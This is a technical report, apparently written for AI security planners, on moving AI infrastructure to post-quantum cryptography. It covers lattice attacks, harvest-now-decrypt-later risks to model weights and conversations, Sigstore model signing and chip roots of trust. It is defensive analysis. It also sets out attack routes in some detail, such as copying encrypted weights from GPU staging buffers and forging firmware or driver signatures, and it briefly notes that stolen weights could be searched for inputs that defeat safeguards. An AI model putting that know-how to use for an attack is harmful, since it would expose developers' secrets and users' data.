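Anthropic published a more worrying result on 30 November, found with unreleased Claude models (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits the extra structure that polynomials give ML-KEM's lattice. In a passage that the cr.yp.to blog (2026) quoted in June, the scheme's designers had found it reassuring that the best known attacks did not use this structure.

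For a fixed number of polynomials with *n* coefficients each, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. That is far slower than cryptographers expected, but the attack still requires far too much computation to be practical at real sizes. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers who saw the results before publication, estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break ML-KEM-512. ML-KEM's stronger versions also use more polynomials rather than longer ones, so the growth rate for a fixed number of polynomials doesn't apply to them.

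Cryptographers are still concerned because a smaller multiplier in the exponent would make the attack much faster, as a rough calculation shows. For ML-KEM, *n* is 256, and 256 raised to the power log₂ 256 is 2⁶⁴. An attack that takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps therefore has a multiplier above 15. Reducing the multiplier to 2 would lower the number of steps to about 2¹²⁸, ignoring smaller factors. The review group expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make real keys any easier to break.

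Anthropic found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice scheme with an ordinary computer, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. But it wrote that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. This strengthens the case for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme outside NIST's standards. Agreeing on a key with its largest version takes about 43 kilobytes of data, which is more than the roughly 3 kilobytes for ML-KEM-1024 but still tiny compared with a file of model weights.

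The review group recommends continuing to replace RSA and elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also recommends choosing the highest security level each application can support. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises existing users of the lattice standards to change nothing for now, because a mistake in a rushed replacement is a greater risk than the attack.

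On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They didn't name the algorithms, as Paoletto notes in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. The National Security Agency left its lattice standards unchanged and urged operators of national security systems to adopt them faster.

### Leaks from software and chips

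Attackers have had more success against programs and chips that run ML-KEM than against its mathematics. In late 2023, researchers noticed that several implementations divided a secret-dependent value by 3,329, using an instruction that takes longer for some values than others. On some small processors, an attacker could recover the private key within hours by timing the program. In 2024, Antoon Purnal found that a compiler had turned carefully written code into machine instructions whose timing depended on the secret, and he recovered an ML-KEM-512 key in under ten minutes.

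Power consumption can leak secrets too. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) cites a 2025 attack on ML-KEM's key generation that needs only one power measurement. Neural networks have also extracted AES keys from protected implementations using power measurements. The usual defence, masking, splits each secret into random pieces so that no single piece reveals anything about it. Masking makes the computation slower or the circuit larger, and neural networks have defeated at least one masking scheme designed for AES.

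A firmware update can fix a timing flaw in software, but not a leak in a fixed circuit.

### How hybrids combine two algorithms

In a hybrid key exchange, the two sides run both an elliptic-curve exchange and ML-KEM, which gives them two shared secrets. They join the secrets end to end and feed them into a key derivation function, usually with a record of the messages exchanged. The function hashes this input to produce session keys. An attacker who knows one secret still has to find the other, because changing any bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. Adding P-384 to ML-KEM-1024 increases the data exchanged by only about 6%.

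A composite signature consists of two signatures on the same message, each made with a different algorithm. The verifier needs both public keys and must reject the message unless both signatures are valid. If one valid signature were enough, an attacker would only have to break the weaker algorithm. The verifier must also reject a signature that has been taken out of a composite and presented alone, so the signer includes a label in the signed data that identifies the pair of algorithms.

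Hybrids have already been useful. In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real web traffic, combined with the elliptic-curve exchange X25519. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded that traffic still couldn't read it.

But a hybrid with an elliptic curve offers little protection against Anthropic's type of attack, because any quantum computer able to run it on ML-KEM could almost certainly break the elliptic curve too. The elliptic-curve half protects only against flaws in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer can exploit, and only until a CRQC exists. To guard against a quantum attack on structured lattices, designers would have to combine ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme, such as HQC or FrodoKEM.

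### The dispute over hybrids

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and its French counterpart, ANSSI, have long recommended using lattice schemes only in hybrids during the transition. Pappalardo and colleagues, who designed the cat-qubit attack on RSA, also recommend hybrids for this period. The NSA doesn't require hybrids, arguing that they make systems more complex and harder to connect with one another, and that organisations will later need another migration to remove the elliptic-curve half. In March, Stern (2026) presented the NSA's list of approved algorithms, which includes ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, and expected no major revisions.

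The sharpest argument has been over using ML-KEM alone in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Supporters want simpler software that meets the NSA's requirements. In a June 2026 blog post, Bernstein asked why anyone would discard "a broadly deployed low-cost mitigation" when ML-KEM software could still contain serious flaws. TLS now officially supports ML-KEM, as do most browsers and web servers.

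Companies that sell in both Europe and the United States may have to meet the recommendations of both. *Comments on EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025) calls for Europe's recommendations to match those already published elsewhere, because many companies are well into development.

Bernstein has the better argument for key exchange, where the second algorithm adds little work and a mistake could expose years of recorded traffic. The NSA's concern about complexity is stronger for signatures, because a composite signature needs two sets of keys and extra checking code, and a bug in a chip's read-only boot code is permanent.

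### Choosing an algorithm for a chip that nobody can patch

Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change algorithms matters more than confidence in any one of them. But read-only boot code can't be changed, so its algorithm has to last as long as the chip. A composite of ECDSA and ML-DSA is a poor choice for this code, because once a CRQC can break ECDSA, the chip would depend on ML-DSA alone.

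Hash-based signatures are a better choice. They don't rely on lattices, and they add little new risk, because the chip already depends on a hash function to identify its firmware. Under any signature scheme, anyone who could create malicious firmware with the same hash as a genuine version could reuse the genuine version's signature. The German and French agencies accept hash-based signatures without a second algorithm.

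ML-DSA is more practical for attestation, where the chip itself has to sign. If the ML-DSA code is in updatable firmware and someone breaks the scheme, the manufacturer can send a replacement signed with a hash-based scheme, which the boot code can still trust.

The same kind of update could replace ML-KEM, but it would only protect future sessions. Weights that must stay secret after a CRQC exists need from the start a key exchange that would stay secure if lattice schemes were broken, which means pairing ML-KEM with a post-quantum scheme that isn't based on lattices.

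## Which AI secrets can be recorded now and decrypted later, and how is that prevented?

An eavesdropper can record any AI secret sent today over a network or cable protected by an RSA or elliptic-curve key exchange, then decrypt it once a quantum computer can break that exchange. Security engineers call this attack "harvest now, decrypt later". It most threatens secrets that will still matter in the late 2030s, such as users' conversations and evaluations of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Most model weights will probably have lost their value by then.

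Switching to a post-quantum key exchange prevents the attack only for traffic sent afterward. Much of the web has already switched, but the link between the CPU and an NVIDIA H100 still relies on elliptic curves.

### How the attack works

Most web traffic and many transfers inside and between data centres use a protocol called TLS. An attack on a connection using the current version, TLS 1.3, has four steps.

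1. The eavesdropper records the opening messages, which contain *aG* and *bG* in the clear, and the AES ciphertext that follows.
2. They store both. The opening messages take up only about 2 kilobytes, but the eavesdropper has to keep every byte, because the two sides mix a hash of these messages into their session keys.
3. Years later, a quantum computer calculates *a* from *aG*.
4. An ordinary computer calculates *abG*, derives the session keys and decrypts the data.

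Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, tested every step except the third. They modified the encryption software to write out the private numbers that a CRQC would find. A separate program then used these numbers to decrypt the recorded traffic in all four protocols they tried, including SSH, which administrators use to control servers and copy files, and two versions of TLS.

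Storing recorded traffic is cheap. Blanco-Romero and colleagues use a cloud price of $12.16 per terabyte per year as an upper bound. At that price, keeping a one-terabyte recording of model weights for 15 years would cost about $180. Blank tape costs about $5 per terabyte. Storing 1% of the world's internet traffic would cost about $1.1 billion a year, which a large intelligence agency could afford. These figures leave out the harder part, getting access to the right cable.

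### Is anyone doing this?

There is good public evidence that intelligence agencies intercept traffic in bulk and that their rules let them keep what they can't yet read. The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described the tapping of communications lines (RFC Editor, *Ten Years After*, 2023). Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, intelligence agencies must generally delete certain intercepted communications involving Americans after five years, but encrypted ones are exempt. NSA rules for another surveillance programme allow the agency to keep encrypted material for as long as it is useful in cryptanalysis, according to an analysis on the law website Just Security. A declassified NSA records schedule from the National Archives has a similar provision for some intercepted traffic, with a review every five years.

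The Venona project is a precedent for recording encrypted messages and decrypting them later. American codebreakers worked until 1980 on Soviet telegrams that the United States had collected in the 1940s. They relied on Soviet mistakes in using the cipher, not on a new kind of computer, but the telegrams were worth keeping for decades.

The evidence that anyone is collecting traffic specifically for a quantum computer is weaker and comes mainly from official statements. The NSA said on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). Other US government statements are more cautious. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) warns only that adversaries "could" copy data and decrypt it later, and Mothukuri and Parizi cite joint guidance from three agencies, including the NSA, that adversaries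 "may" be doing so. The NSA may have classified evidence, but it also wants organisations to migrate to quantum-resistant encryption faster.

Nobody has publicly documented an attacker recording encrypted model weights to decrypt later. However, a passive tap leaves little trace, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare.

### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca, co-author of the expert survey on quantum timelines, proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is moving fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years a secret must stay secret, *y* the number of years until the organisation finishes replacing its key exchange, and *z* the number of years until a CRQC exists. Some secrets will be exposed if

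*x* + *y* > *z*

An organisation sends its last secret with the old method in year *y*, and that secret must stay safe until year *y* + *x*. Suppose secrets must stay safe for five years, migration takes three and a CRQC arrives in seven. The organisation then finishes migrating a year too late, because its last secrets must stay safe until year 8. Only secrets sent in the third year will still be sensitive when the CRQC arrives.

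A secret sent today is exposed if *x* is greater than *z*, whatever the value of *y*, and nothing the organisation does later can change that.

Different parts of one system can also have different values of *y*. A company can update its web servers in months, but if a chip's firmware supports only elliptic curves and can't be changed, *y* is the time until the company replaces the chip. DiMolfetta reports that the NSA has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

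### How long AI secrets last

Blanco-Romero and colleagues use secrecy lifetimes of 25 to 50 years for health records, more than 25 years for classified communications and more than 7 years for financial audits. The table below gives rough, assumed lifetimes for AI secrets, based on these figures where there is a close parallel. The last two columns show how long each secret has to stay confidential if someone sends it at the end of 2026, or at the end of 2029 just before finishing a three-year migration.

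| Asset | Assumed lifetime | Sent at end of 2026: exposed if a CRQC exists before the end of | Sent at end of 2029: exposed if a CRQC exists before the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier weights, for their commercial value | 2 years | 2028 | 2031 |
| Training methods | 5 years | 2031 | 2034 |
| Frontier weights, for their potential misuse | 10 years | 2036 | 2039 |
| Chip designs | 10 years | 2036 | 2039 |
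| User conversations | 25 years | 2051 | 2054 |
| Evaluations of weapons-related abilities | 25 years | 2051 | 2054 |

If a CRQC arrives in 2033, Project Eleven's central forecast, the commercial value of the weights is safe whether the developer sends them today or sends them the same way in 2029. Training methods are safe if the developer sends them today, but not if it sends them in 2029. The other four entries in the table are exposed in both cases. Even if a CRQC takes until 2042, the latest of Project Eleven's scenarios, conversations and weapons evaluations are exposed.

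Training methods have a short lifetime as secrets because rivals often rediscover them and employees take them to new jobs. Chip designs stay sensitive for longer because manufacturers reuse parts of them in later generations. Someone who decrypted an old design could also use it to look for physical weaknesses in chips still in service.

Chatbot conversations can contain medical, legal and sexual details that could embarrass or endanger a person for life. They are also short, so an eavesdropper can store millions of them in the space needed for one set of model weights.

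How long a security evaluation stays sensitive varies too much to show in a single row. A report on a software flaw loses most of its value once everyone has installed the fix, but a report explaining how a model helped testers past a difficult step in making a pathogen could remain dangerous for decades, because no similar fix exists for the biology involved.

### Do old weights matter?

The argument against worrying about old weights is that AI models become outdated quickly. GPT-4 was the best public model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and anyone can now download better ones for free. A spy who recorded its encrypted weights in 2023 and decrypted them in 2033 would gain almost nothing commercially. A state that wants a rival's best model would do better to steal it now, through hacking or an insider, than to wait for a quantum computer.

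But a model that can find serious software flaws or help with a biological weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2036. If equally capable models are free to download by then, releasing the old weights would add little danger. If governments and developers have kept those abilities out of public models, an old recording might be one of the few ways to get them. The recording might also contain a version from before safety training, which would answer requests that the public version refuses.

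Weights can reveal other secrets. Their layout shows the model's architecture, and researchers have extracted memorised training text from models, which might include private or classified documents. A model that has memorised such documents needs to stay secret for as long as they do. An attacker with the weights can also search for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, some of which might still work on its successors.

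A ten-year secrecy lifetime is therefore too long for most weights but reasonable for a few, chiefly those of models with dangerous abilities that no public model has and of models trained on sensitive data. Developers don't have to identify these weights in advance, because post-quantum key exchange adds so little overhead that they can use it for every transfer.

### The paths that weights take

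Weights that leave a training cluster usually cross several links before a GPU can use them. Each link has its own encryption, so each has to be fixed separately.

| Path | Who could record it | Where RSA or elliptic curves remain | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between data centres | Anyone with access to the fibre or network equipment | Links that still use a purely elliptic-curve exchange | A hybrid exchange, or AES keys installed in advance |
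| Storage to the confidential virtual machine | The cloud operator, or anyone who copies the file | Often in the network connection, but AES already protects the file | Protecting the data key |
| Key service to the virtual machine | Anyone who can monitor the network between them | RSA or elliptic-curve wrapping, or an ordinary TLS connection | A hybrid exchange or post-quantum wrapping |
| CPU to GPU on an H100 | The server's operator, or someone with physical access | The elliptic-curve exchange that starts every session | Support for a new exchange in both driver and GPU |

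Recording the last of these paths doesn't necessarily require special equipment. In confidential mode, the sender encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both the CPU and the GPU can reach. Gu and colleagues treat this memory as visible to an attacker who controls the host machine. Such an attacker could copy the ciphertext with software, without attaching an analyser to the PCIe link.

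Asad and Grunseid measured a transfer speed of about 10 gigabytes per second to each GPU in confidential mode. At that speed, an attacker could record a one-terabyte model split evenly across eight GPUs in 12 or 13 seconds, since each GPU receives 125 gigabytes. The attacker would later need to break eight key exchanges, one per GPU. If the exchanges use P-384, a fast superconducting machine would take about 12 hours, at an hour and a half each. IonQ's slower machine would take about 11 months even if the keys were only 256 bits long.

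### The weak point in attested key release

An attacker who already has a copy of the encrypted weights, for example from the owner's cloud storage, only needs to record the few kilobytes of traffic in which the key service delivers the data key after attestation.

Attestation doesn't prevent an eavesdropper from recording an encrypted key now and decrypting it later. The key service checks that a machine is genuine before sending it the key, but the eavesdropper can record the transmission without impersonating anyone.

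Fresh key pairs don't help much when the same secret is sent in many sessions. Normally, a new key exchange for each session forces the attacker to run Shor's algorithm once per session. But if a developer runs one model on a thousand servers, the key service may send the same data key a thousand times, and an attacker who records any one of those deliveries has to break only that one to get the key.

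Owners can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights under a different data key for each site, so that an attacker who breaks one key delivery can decrypt only that site's copy. The full solution is to protect every key delivery with a post-quantum exchange. Owners who do this should also re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, since someone may already have recorded a delivery of the old key. Re-encryption protects copies of the file made from then on, but not copies an attacker already has.

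### The hybrid exchange, message by message

The most common replacement is X25519MLKEM768, which combines the elliptic-curve exchange X25519 with ML-KEM-768. *Post-Quantum Cryptography: Migrating to ML-KEM, ML-DSA, and a Crypto-Agile Future* outlines how it works in TLS 1.3.

1. The client, for example a virtual machine requesting a data key, creates one key pair for each algorithm. Its first message contains both public keys, which take up 1,184 bytes for ML-KEM and 32 for X25519.
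2. The server uses the ML-KEM public key to encrypt a fresh random value. It also creates its own X25519 key pair. Its reply contains the 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext and its 32-byte X25519 public key.
3. The client decrypts the ML-KEM ciphertext and completes the X25519 exchange. Both sides now have two 32-byte secrets, which they combine into the session keys.
4. The server sends its certificate and a signature, both encrypted with the new keys, so that the client can check who it is talking to.

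The signature in the last step usually still uses RSA or ECDSA, but forging it years later wouldn't expose recorded traffic.

ML-KEM adds 2,272 bytes to the exchange and no extra round trips. The client's first message used to fit in one packet, which holds about 1,400 bytes, and now usually needs two. Some older network equipment rejected the longer message when browsers first tried it. Google's Chrome team reported in 2024 that the median time to set up a TLS connection had risen by about 4% on desktop computers. Neither the delay nor the extra data matters for a transfer of weights that lasts minutes or hours.

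To protect weapons evaluations and other information that must stay secret for 25 years, a developer could add a third key exchange, such as FrodoKEM or HQC. This would guard against a future quantum attack on ML-KEM and require sending a few tens of kilobytes of extra data.

### Protection without a new algorithm

Two sites that regularly exchange weights can avoid public-key cryptography if an employee carries a 256-bit AES key from one to the other. The sites then encrypt the weights with that key before sending them. This works for a handful of data centres but is impractical for thousands of servers or millions of users.

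Another option, which SSH allows, is to repeat the key exchange during a transfer so that the attacker has to break many keys. When Blanco-Romero and colleagues sent 5 megabytes with frequent exchanges, an attacker would have needed 37 keys to read it all, and the amount of data sent rose by only 2.1%. The key update built into TLS 1.3 doesn't have this benefit because it calculates each new key from the previous one.

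If a one-terabyte model is transferred with a new 256-bit key exchange every gigabyte, an attacker would need 1,000 keys to decrypt all of it. At 20 minutes per key, a fast machine would find them in two weeks. IonQ's machine, at 41 days per key, would take 112 years. Repeated exchanges could therefore protect weights against the slower designs but would only delay an attacker with a fast one. They would not protect a data key, because it fits into a single exchange.

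### Who has switched

The web has adopted post-quantum key exchange fastest. By late 2025, more than half of the traffic from human users on Cloudflare's network used it, according to Blanco-Romero and colleagues. Google had added it to Chrome and its internal services. People who talk to a chatbot through an up-to-date browser therefore often have this protection, if the chatbot's servers also support it. Most conversations from 2023 lack it because Chrome didn't turn on hybrid post-quantum key exchange by default until 2024.

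The messaging app Signal added a post-quantum key exchange in 2023. Apple's iMessage added one in 2024 and repeats it every 50 messages or 7 days.

Cloud providers offer the hybrid on many services but don't always use it by default. Microsoft aims to complete its whole transition by 2033. Amazon supports the hybrid on its load balancers, which receive traffic for customers' applications, and in 2025 it added ML-KEM to connections with its key-management service. Google began a trial of ML-KEM keys in its own key-management service later that year. Developers can therefore protect data keys in transit today if the software at both ends supports ML-KEM.

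Server administration is further behind. The security company Forescout found that by April 2026, 50% of the IT devices it tracks had a version of OpenSSH, the most common SSH software, that supports post-quantum exchange. The share was 28% for internet-connected gadgets and 16% for industrial equipment. Forescout counted devices that could use the new exchange rather than connections that used it.

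*MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026) also reports that MITRE, an American research organisation, found vendors already shipping post-quantum key exchange while post-quantum signatures lagged.

Confidential computing is an exception to this pattern because its key exchange partly runs in closed firmware. NVIDIA's published driver code for the H100 allows only an elliptic-curve exchange with the GPU. A developer can switch every network connection to hybrid key exchange and still send the weights to the GPU encrypted under a key that a CRQC could recover.

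Even when both ends support the hybrid, administrators have to check that the connection uses it. If one side lacks ML-KEM, TLS normally falls back to an elliptic curve without warning, and the connection works as before. A key service can prevent this fallback by refusing any client that doesn't offer the hybrid.

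## How are firmware, model weights and AI software signed against quantum forgery?

Manufacturers can already sign firmware with hash-based algorithms that resist quantum attack, but the main tools for signing model weights and software packages still use elliptic curves. Most of these signatures can safely move to quantum-resistant algorithms later than key exchange can, except those checked by verifiers that nobody can update and those on records that people will still need to trust after a CRQC exists.

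### The deadline depends on the verifier

To forge a signature, an attacker needs the signer's private key and a verifier that still accepts signatures made with it. A server that checks downloaded models can switch algorithms in 2030 and be safe from a CRQC built in 2033. But a chip whose boot code accepts only one RSA key will accept that key for as long as the chip is in use, so it has to be protected before it leaves the factory. If that chip goes on sale in 2028 and runs for eight years, a CRQC built in 2033 leaves it open to forged firmware for three years.

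Adding a post-quantum signature such as ML-DSA to a file doesn't protect anyone from quantum forgery until verifiers stop accepting the old signature alone, which could be years later.

### Firmware and one-time keys

NIST approved the hash-based signature schemes LMS and XMSS in October 2020, almost four years before it published the lattice-based ML-DSA. In September 2022 the NSA recommended adopting LMS and XMSS by the end of 2025, according to a timeline from Sigstore (2025), an open-source project for signing software. Cryptographers already trusted hash functions, so these schemes needed less new scrutiny than lattice-based ones. Their one-time keys also suit firmware, because a manufacturer signs few releases, usually in one place.

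Sigstore labels both recommendations as superseded and warns that LMS and XMSS are very hard to implement safely. But in May 2026, NIST still listed its 2020 standard for these two schemes alongside ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

The difficulty lies in the signing service, which must never use a key twice. It normally keeps the private key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key. A release could go through it like this:

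1. An engineer submits the hash of the new firmware, and a colleague approves it.
2. The module looks up the next unused key, say number 41.
3. It writes 42 to permanent memory.
4. Only then does it sign with key 41 and output the signature.

If the power fails after step 3, the manufacturer loses one key. If the module signed first and saved the number afterwards, a power failure could make it use key 41 twice.

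A company can back up an RSA key by copying it to a second module in another city, but two copies of an LMS key would both use the same one-time key next. NIST's standard therefore forbids exporting an LMS private key from its module. The manufacturer can instead generate a separate tree of keys at each site and use one top-level tree to sign the sites' public keys. If a fire destroys one site, the others can keep signing with their own unused keys. Each release then carries two LMS signatures, which together take up a few kilobytes.

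The number of keys in a tree also limits how many releases the tree can sign. A company that signs weekly updates for ten products uses 520 keys a year, so a tree of 1,024 keys would run out in under two years. A tree of 32,768 keys would last 63 years, and its signatures would be only 160 bytes longer.

SLH-DSA avoids this record-keeping, and its longer signatures add little to firmware that takes up megabytes. A manufacturer that doubts its own signing service should probably use SLH-DSA rather than risk reusing an LMS key.

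### Model weights

Nobody can tell by looking at a model's weights whether someone has tampered with them. Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives two examples in the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). In the first, several accounts on the model-sharing site Hugging Face have offered Llama models. One belongs to Meta, which makes Llama, but others belong to security researchers who wanted to show that people can't rely on a familiar name. In the second, an intern corrupted a saved checkpoint so that a colleague's training run would restart from it.

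Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a standard way to sign models. The signer can use a long-lived key, a company certificate or Sigstore, which removes the need to look after a key:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model, including the weights and configuration, and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
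2. The developer logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the tool generates a fresh key pair.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account for about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and certificate.

A user checks the signature, the account name and the log entry, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. The log entry shows that the developer signed during the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

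NVIDIA signs new models on its hub, and Kaggle's upload software signs models automatically. Maruseac hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification, which would protect users who never check signatures themselves.

The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists no post-quantum option. Signers who keep their key on a hardware token must use P-256, P-384 or P-521, elliptic curves that don't resist quantum attack. Sigstore itself hard-codes ECDSA on P-256 in most places, according to Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026).

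Size is no obstacle to replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA-65. The signature covers only the manifest of file hashes, so ML-DSA-65 adds 3,309 bytes however large the files are. For a 1-terabyte model, that is about three billionths of the total. Hashing the files takes most of the signing time, about eight minutes at 2 gigabytes per second, and takes just as long with ECDSA.

### Packages, containers and drivers

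Companies have traditionally signed drivers and other programs with a code-signing certificate that lasts for a year or more. A timestamp authority then signs the program's hash and the current time, so that the program still passes signature checks after the certificate expires. Every copy of the program includes the certificate, which contains the public key. A quantum attacker could compute the private key from it and sign a malicious GPU driver. If the attacker had also broken the timestamp authority's key, they could backdate the signature and keep using the certificate after it expired.

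Newer systems for packages and containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, often use Sigstore, as do the package collections npm and PyPI. Sigstore's short-lived keys give an attacker little time. The fast machine in Google's estimate would need 9 to 12 minutes to break a 256-bit key after the public key is revealed, about as long as the certificate lasts. But the attacker could instead break the long-lived keys of Fulcio or Rekor.

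Sigstore developer Hayden-IO explains in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm* that an attacker who broke Fulcio's key could forge a certificate in any developer's name, but would have to enter it in Rekor, where the real developer could notice it. An attacker who also broke Rekor's key could hide the forgery.

Rekor is a transparency log, a Merkle tree that only grows. The log regularly signs the tree's root to produce a checkpoint. Independent "witnesses" confirm that the new tree contains everything in the old one and add their own signatures. This stops the log from showing one history to a victim and another to everyone else. An attacker who could forge both the log's and the witnesses' signatures could show a victim a false history. TrustFabric, a Google team that builds software for such logs, points out that the attacker could also make an honest log look dishonest by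 forging a checkpoint that contradicts its real ones.

Hayden-IO therefore proposes adding an ML-DSA-65 signature to Rekor's checkpoints before changing anything else. Each checkpoint uses hashes to commit to every earlier entry, so one 3.3-kilobyte signature covers the log's whole history up to that point. Once quantum attacks became possible, users would reject elliptic-curve signatures logged after a chosen entry but still trust the earlier ones. The checkpoint signature wouldn't prevent forgeries in the meantime, and they would be discovered only if developers monitored the log for their own names.

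*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026), a talk by a Red Hat engineer, compares this approach with two ways of protecting the certificates. One uses hybrid certificates, which each carry their own ML-DSA signature. In the other, a batched design, Fulcio puts up to 295 certificates in a Merkle tree and signs only the root.

| Design | Certificate | Log entry | Complete signature file |
|---|---|---|---|
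| Sigstore today | 750 bytes | 1.7 KB | 6.5 KB |
| Post-quantum signatures on the log | 750 bytes | 6.4 KB | 16.9 KB |
| Hybrid certificates | 7.9 KB | 19.3 KB | 43.6 KB |
| Batched certificates | 550 bytes | 490 bytes per certificate in a full batch | 15.1 KB |

Even the largest of these files is tiny compared with a model, but the log stores an entry for every package anyone signs. With 100 million entries, hybrid certificates would increase the log's size from 170 gigabytes to 1.9 terabytes. Batching saves that space but makes signers wait for a batch to fill and requires every user to update their software. In all three designs, the signature on the package itself uses elliptic curves unless the signer chooses a post-quantum key.

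Trail of Bits, a security company, has spent two years making Sigstore's algorithms replaceable, and has written test versions of LMS and ML-DSA. Supporting several algorithms can be dangerous if the signed data controls which one is used. Some programs that checked web login tokens read the signature algorithm from the token itself and accepted "none", so anyone could forge a token. Sigstore's users instead choose from a fixed list of algorithms in their settings, and the signed file can't override their choice.

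Sigstore has added ML-DSA to its file format for experiments. It will not use ML-DSA in its public service until there is a well-tested version in the standard library of Go, the language most of its software uses. Conner had to work around that library because it rejected certificates with ML-DSA keys, and left the migration date open.

### Old records after the keys break

Once a CRQC exists, an old signature on an evaluation result, attestation report, audit log or training log will no longer be enough to show that the record is genuine. A developer could also claim that a genuine result was forged. More of these records will soon exist, because OpenSSF plans to let developers sign evaluation scores and statements about which model they derived another from.

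To preserve a signed record, its keeper needs proof that the signature existed before anyone could forge it. If the original signer is still available, it can sign the record again with a post-quantum key. An H100 can't do this with its present attestation key, so an archive or regulator has to check the chip's signature while forgery is still infeasible, then sign a dated statement that it was valid.

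A timestamp serves the same purpose without anyone vouching for the contents. The timestamping authority receives only a hash of the record and signs it together with the time, using ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme. If ML-DSA later looks weak, the keeper gets a new timestamp that covers the record, the old signature and the old timestamp. Each renewal has to happen before the previous algorithm fails. Keepers can also avoid signatures by publishing the hash where nobody can rewrite it. The company Surety has done this since the 1990s in the classified pages of the *New York Times*.

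Logs let these methods protect large collections with little extra work. Suppose a data centre produces a million attestation reports in a year, hashes each one with SHA-384 and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree with a 48-byte root. One timestamp on the root then protects all the reports. The data centre can prove years later that a report was among them by supplying the report and 20 neighbouring hashes, which take up 960 bytes.

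A future investigator would need the report, the certificates, the nonce, the reference measurements and evidence that NVIDIA had not revoked the chip's certificate, so the archive should keep all of these under the same timestamp. A timestamp proves only that the record existed by that date, not that the developer entered true results. Records must be stamped before the first CRQC exists, and since that date is uncertain, it is safest to stamp them when they are made.

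### Why signatures lag behind key exchange

Post-quantum signatures have spread far more slowly than post-quantum key exchange, which is now common on the web. Ivezic reports that MITRE found the same gap among vendors' products. In a survey by DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, only 7% of organisations had quantum-safe or hybrid cryptography on most of their certificates, and deployment had risen by two percentage points in a year.

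Part of the delay is sensible, because "harvest now, decrypt later" doesn't work on signatures, as the *Post-Quantum-Crypto Roadmap* from Let's Encrypt, which issues free website certificates, notes. A new signature scheme also needs support from certificate authorities, the makers of signing hardware and everyone who checks the signatures, whereas a browser and a server can agree on ML-KEM between themselves. Let's Encrypt found that no browser or operating-system maker was yet accepting ML-DSA root certificates. The standard for using ML-DSA in JOSE and COSE, two common formats for signed messages, came out only in April 2026 (Prorock and Steele, 2026, *ML-DSA for JSON Object Signing and Encryption (JOSE)*).

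Post-quantum keys and signatures also make web certificates much larger. A web certificate contains a public key, its issuer's signature and at least two signatures from transparency logs. Together these are about 8.6 kilobytes with ML-DSA-44, compared with about 250 bytes with P-256, and a server sends them whenever a browser opens a new connection. TrustFabric and Let's Encrypt are therefore working on batched certificates for the web too.

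AI developers can solve this before the web does. The model-signing format works with a developer's own keys, and *EVP SIGNATURE ML DSA* documents ML-DSA signing in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. A developer could publish an ML-DSA public key now and, once the model-signing tool supports it, sign each manifest with both ML-DSA and the current algorithm. Users who check both signatures would then be protected against quantum forgery.

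## How do new AI chips get a post-quantum root of trust?

A new AI chip must get its post-quantum root of trust at the factory, because nobody can later change its first boot code or the fused hash of the manufacturer's keys. An open design called Caliptra has supported post-quantum secure boot and attestation since 2025. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but the published driver code for its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still relies on RSA and elliptic curves.

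A chip can have post-quantum secure boot without post-quantum attestation. For example, a chip might check firmware with a hash-based signature but sign its reports with P-384. An attacker with a quantum computer couldn't install firmware that skips a licence check, but could forge the chip's reports on a laptop and defeat a location check. With the opposite combination, the attacker could install forged firmware, but the chip's reports would include that firmware's hash, so a verifier could detect it. An offline licence check has no verifier, so the forged firmware could skip it undetected.

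### What has to change

| Part | NVIDIA H100 | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Checks RSA-3072 signatures | Checks P-384 signatures, plus either LMS or ML-DSA-87 |
| Fused hash | Probably covers an RSA key | Covers a list of P-384 keys and a list of post-quantum keys |
| Device identity | One elliptic-curve key | One P-384 key and one ML-DSA-87 key |
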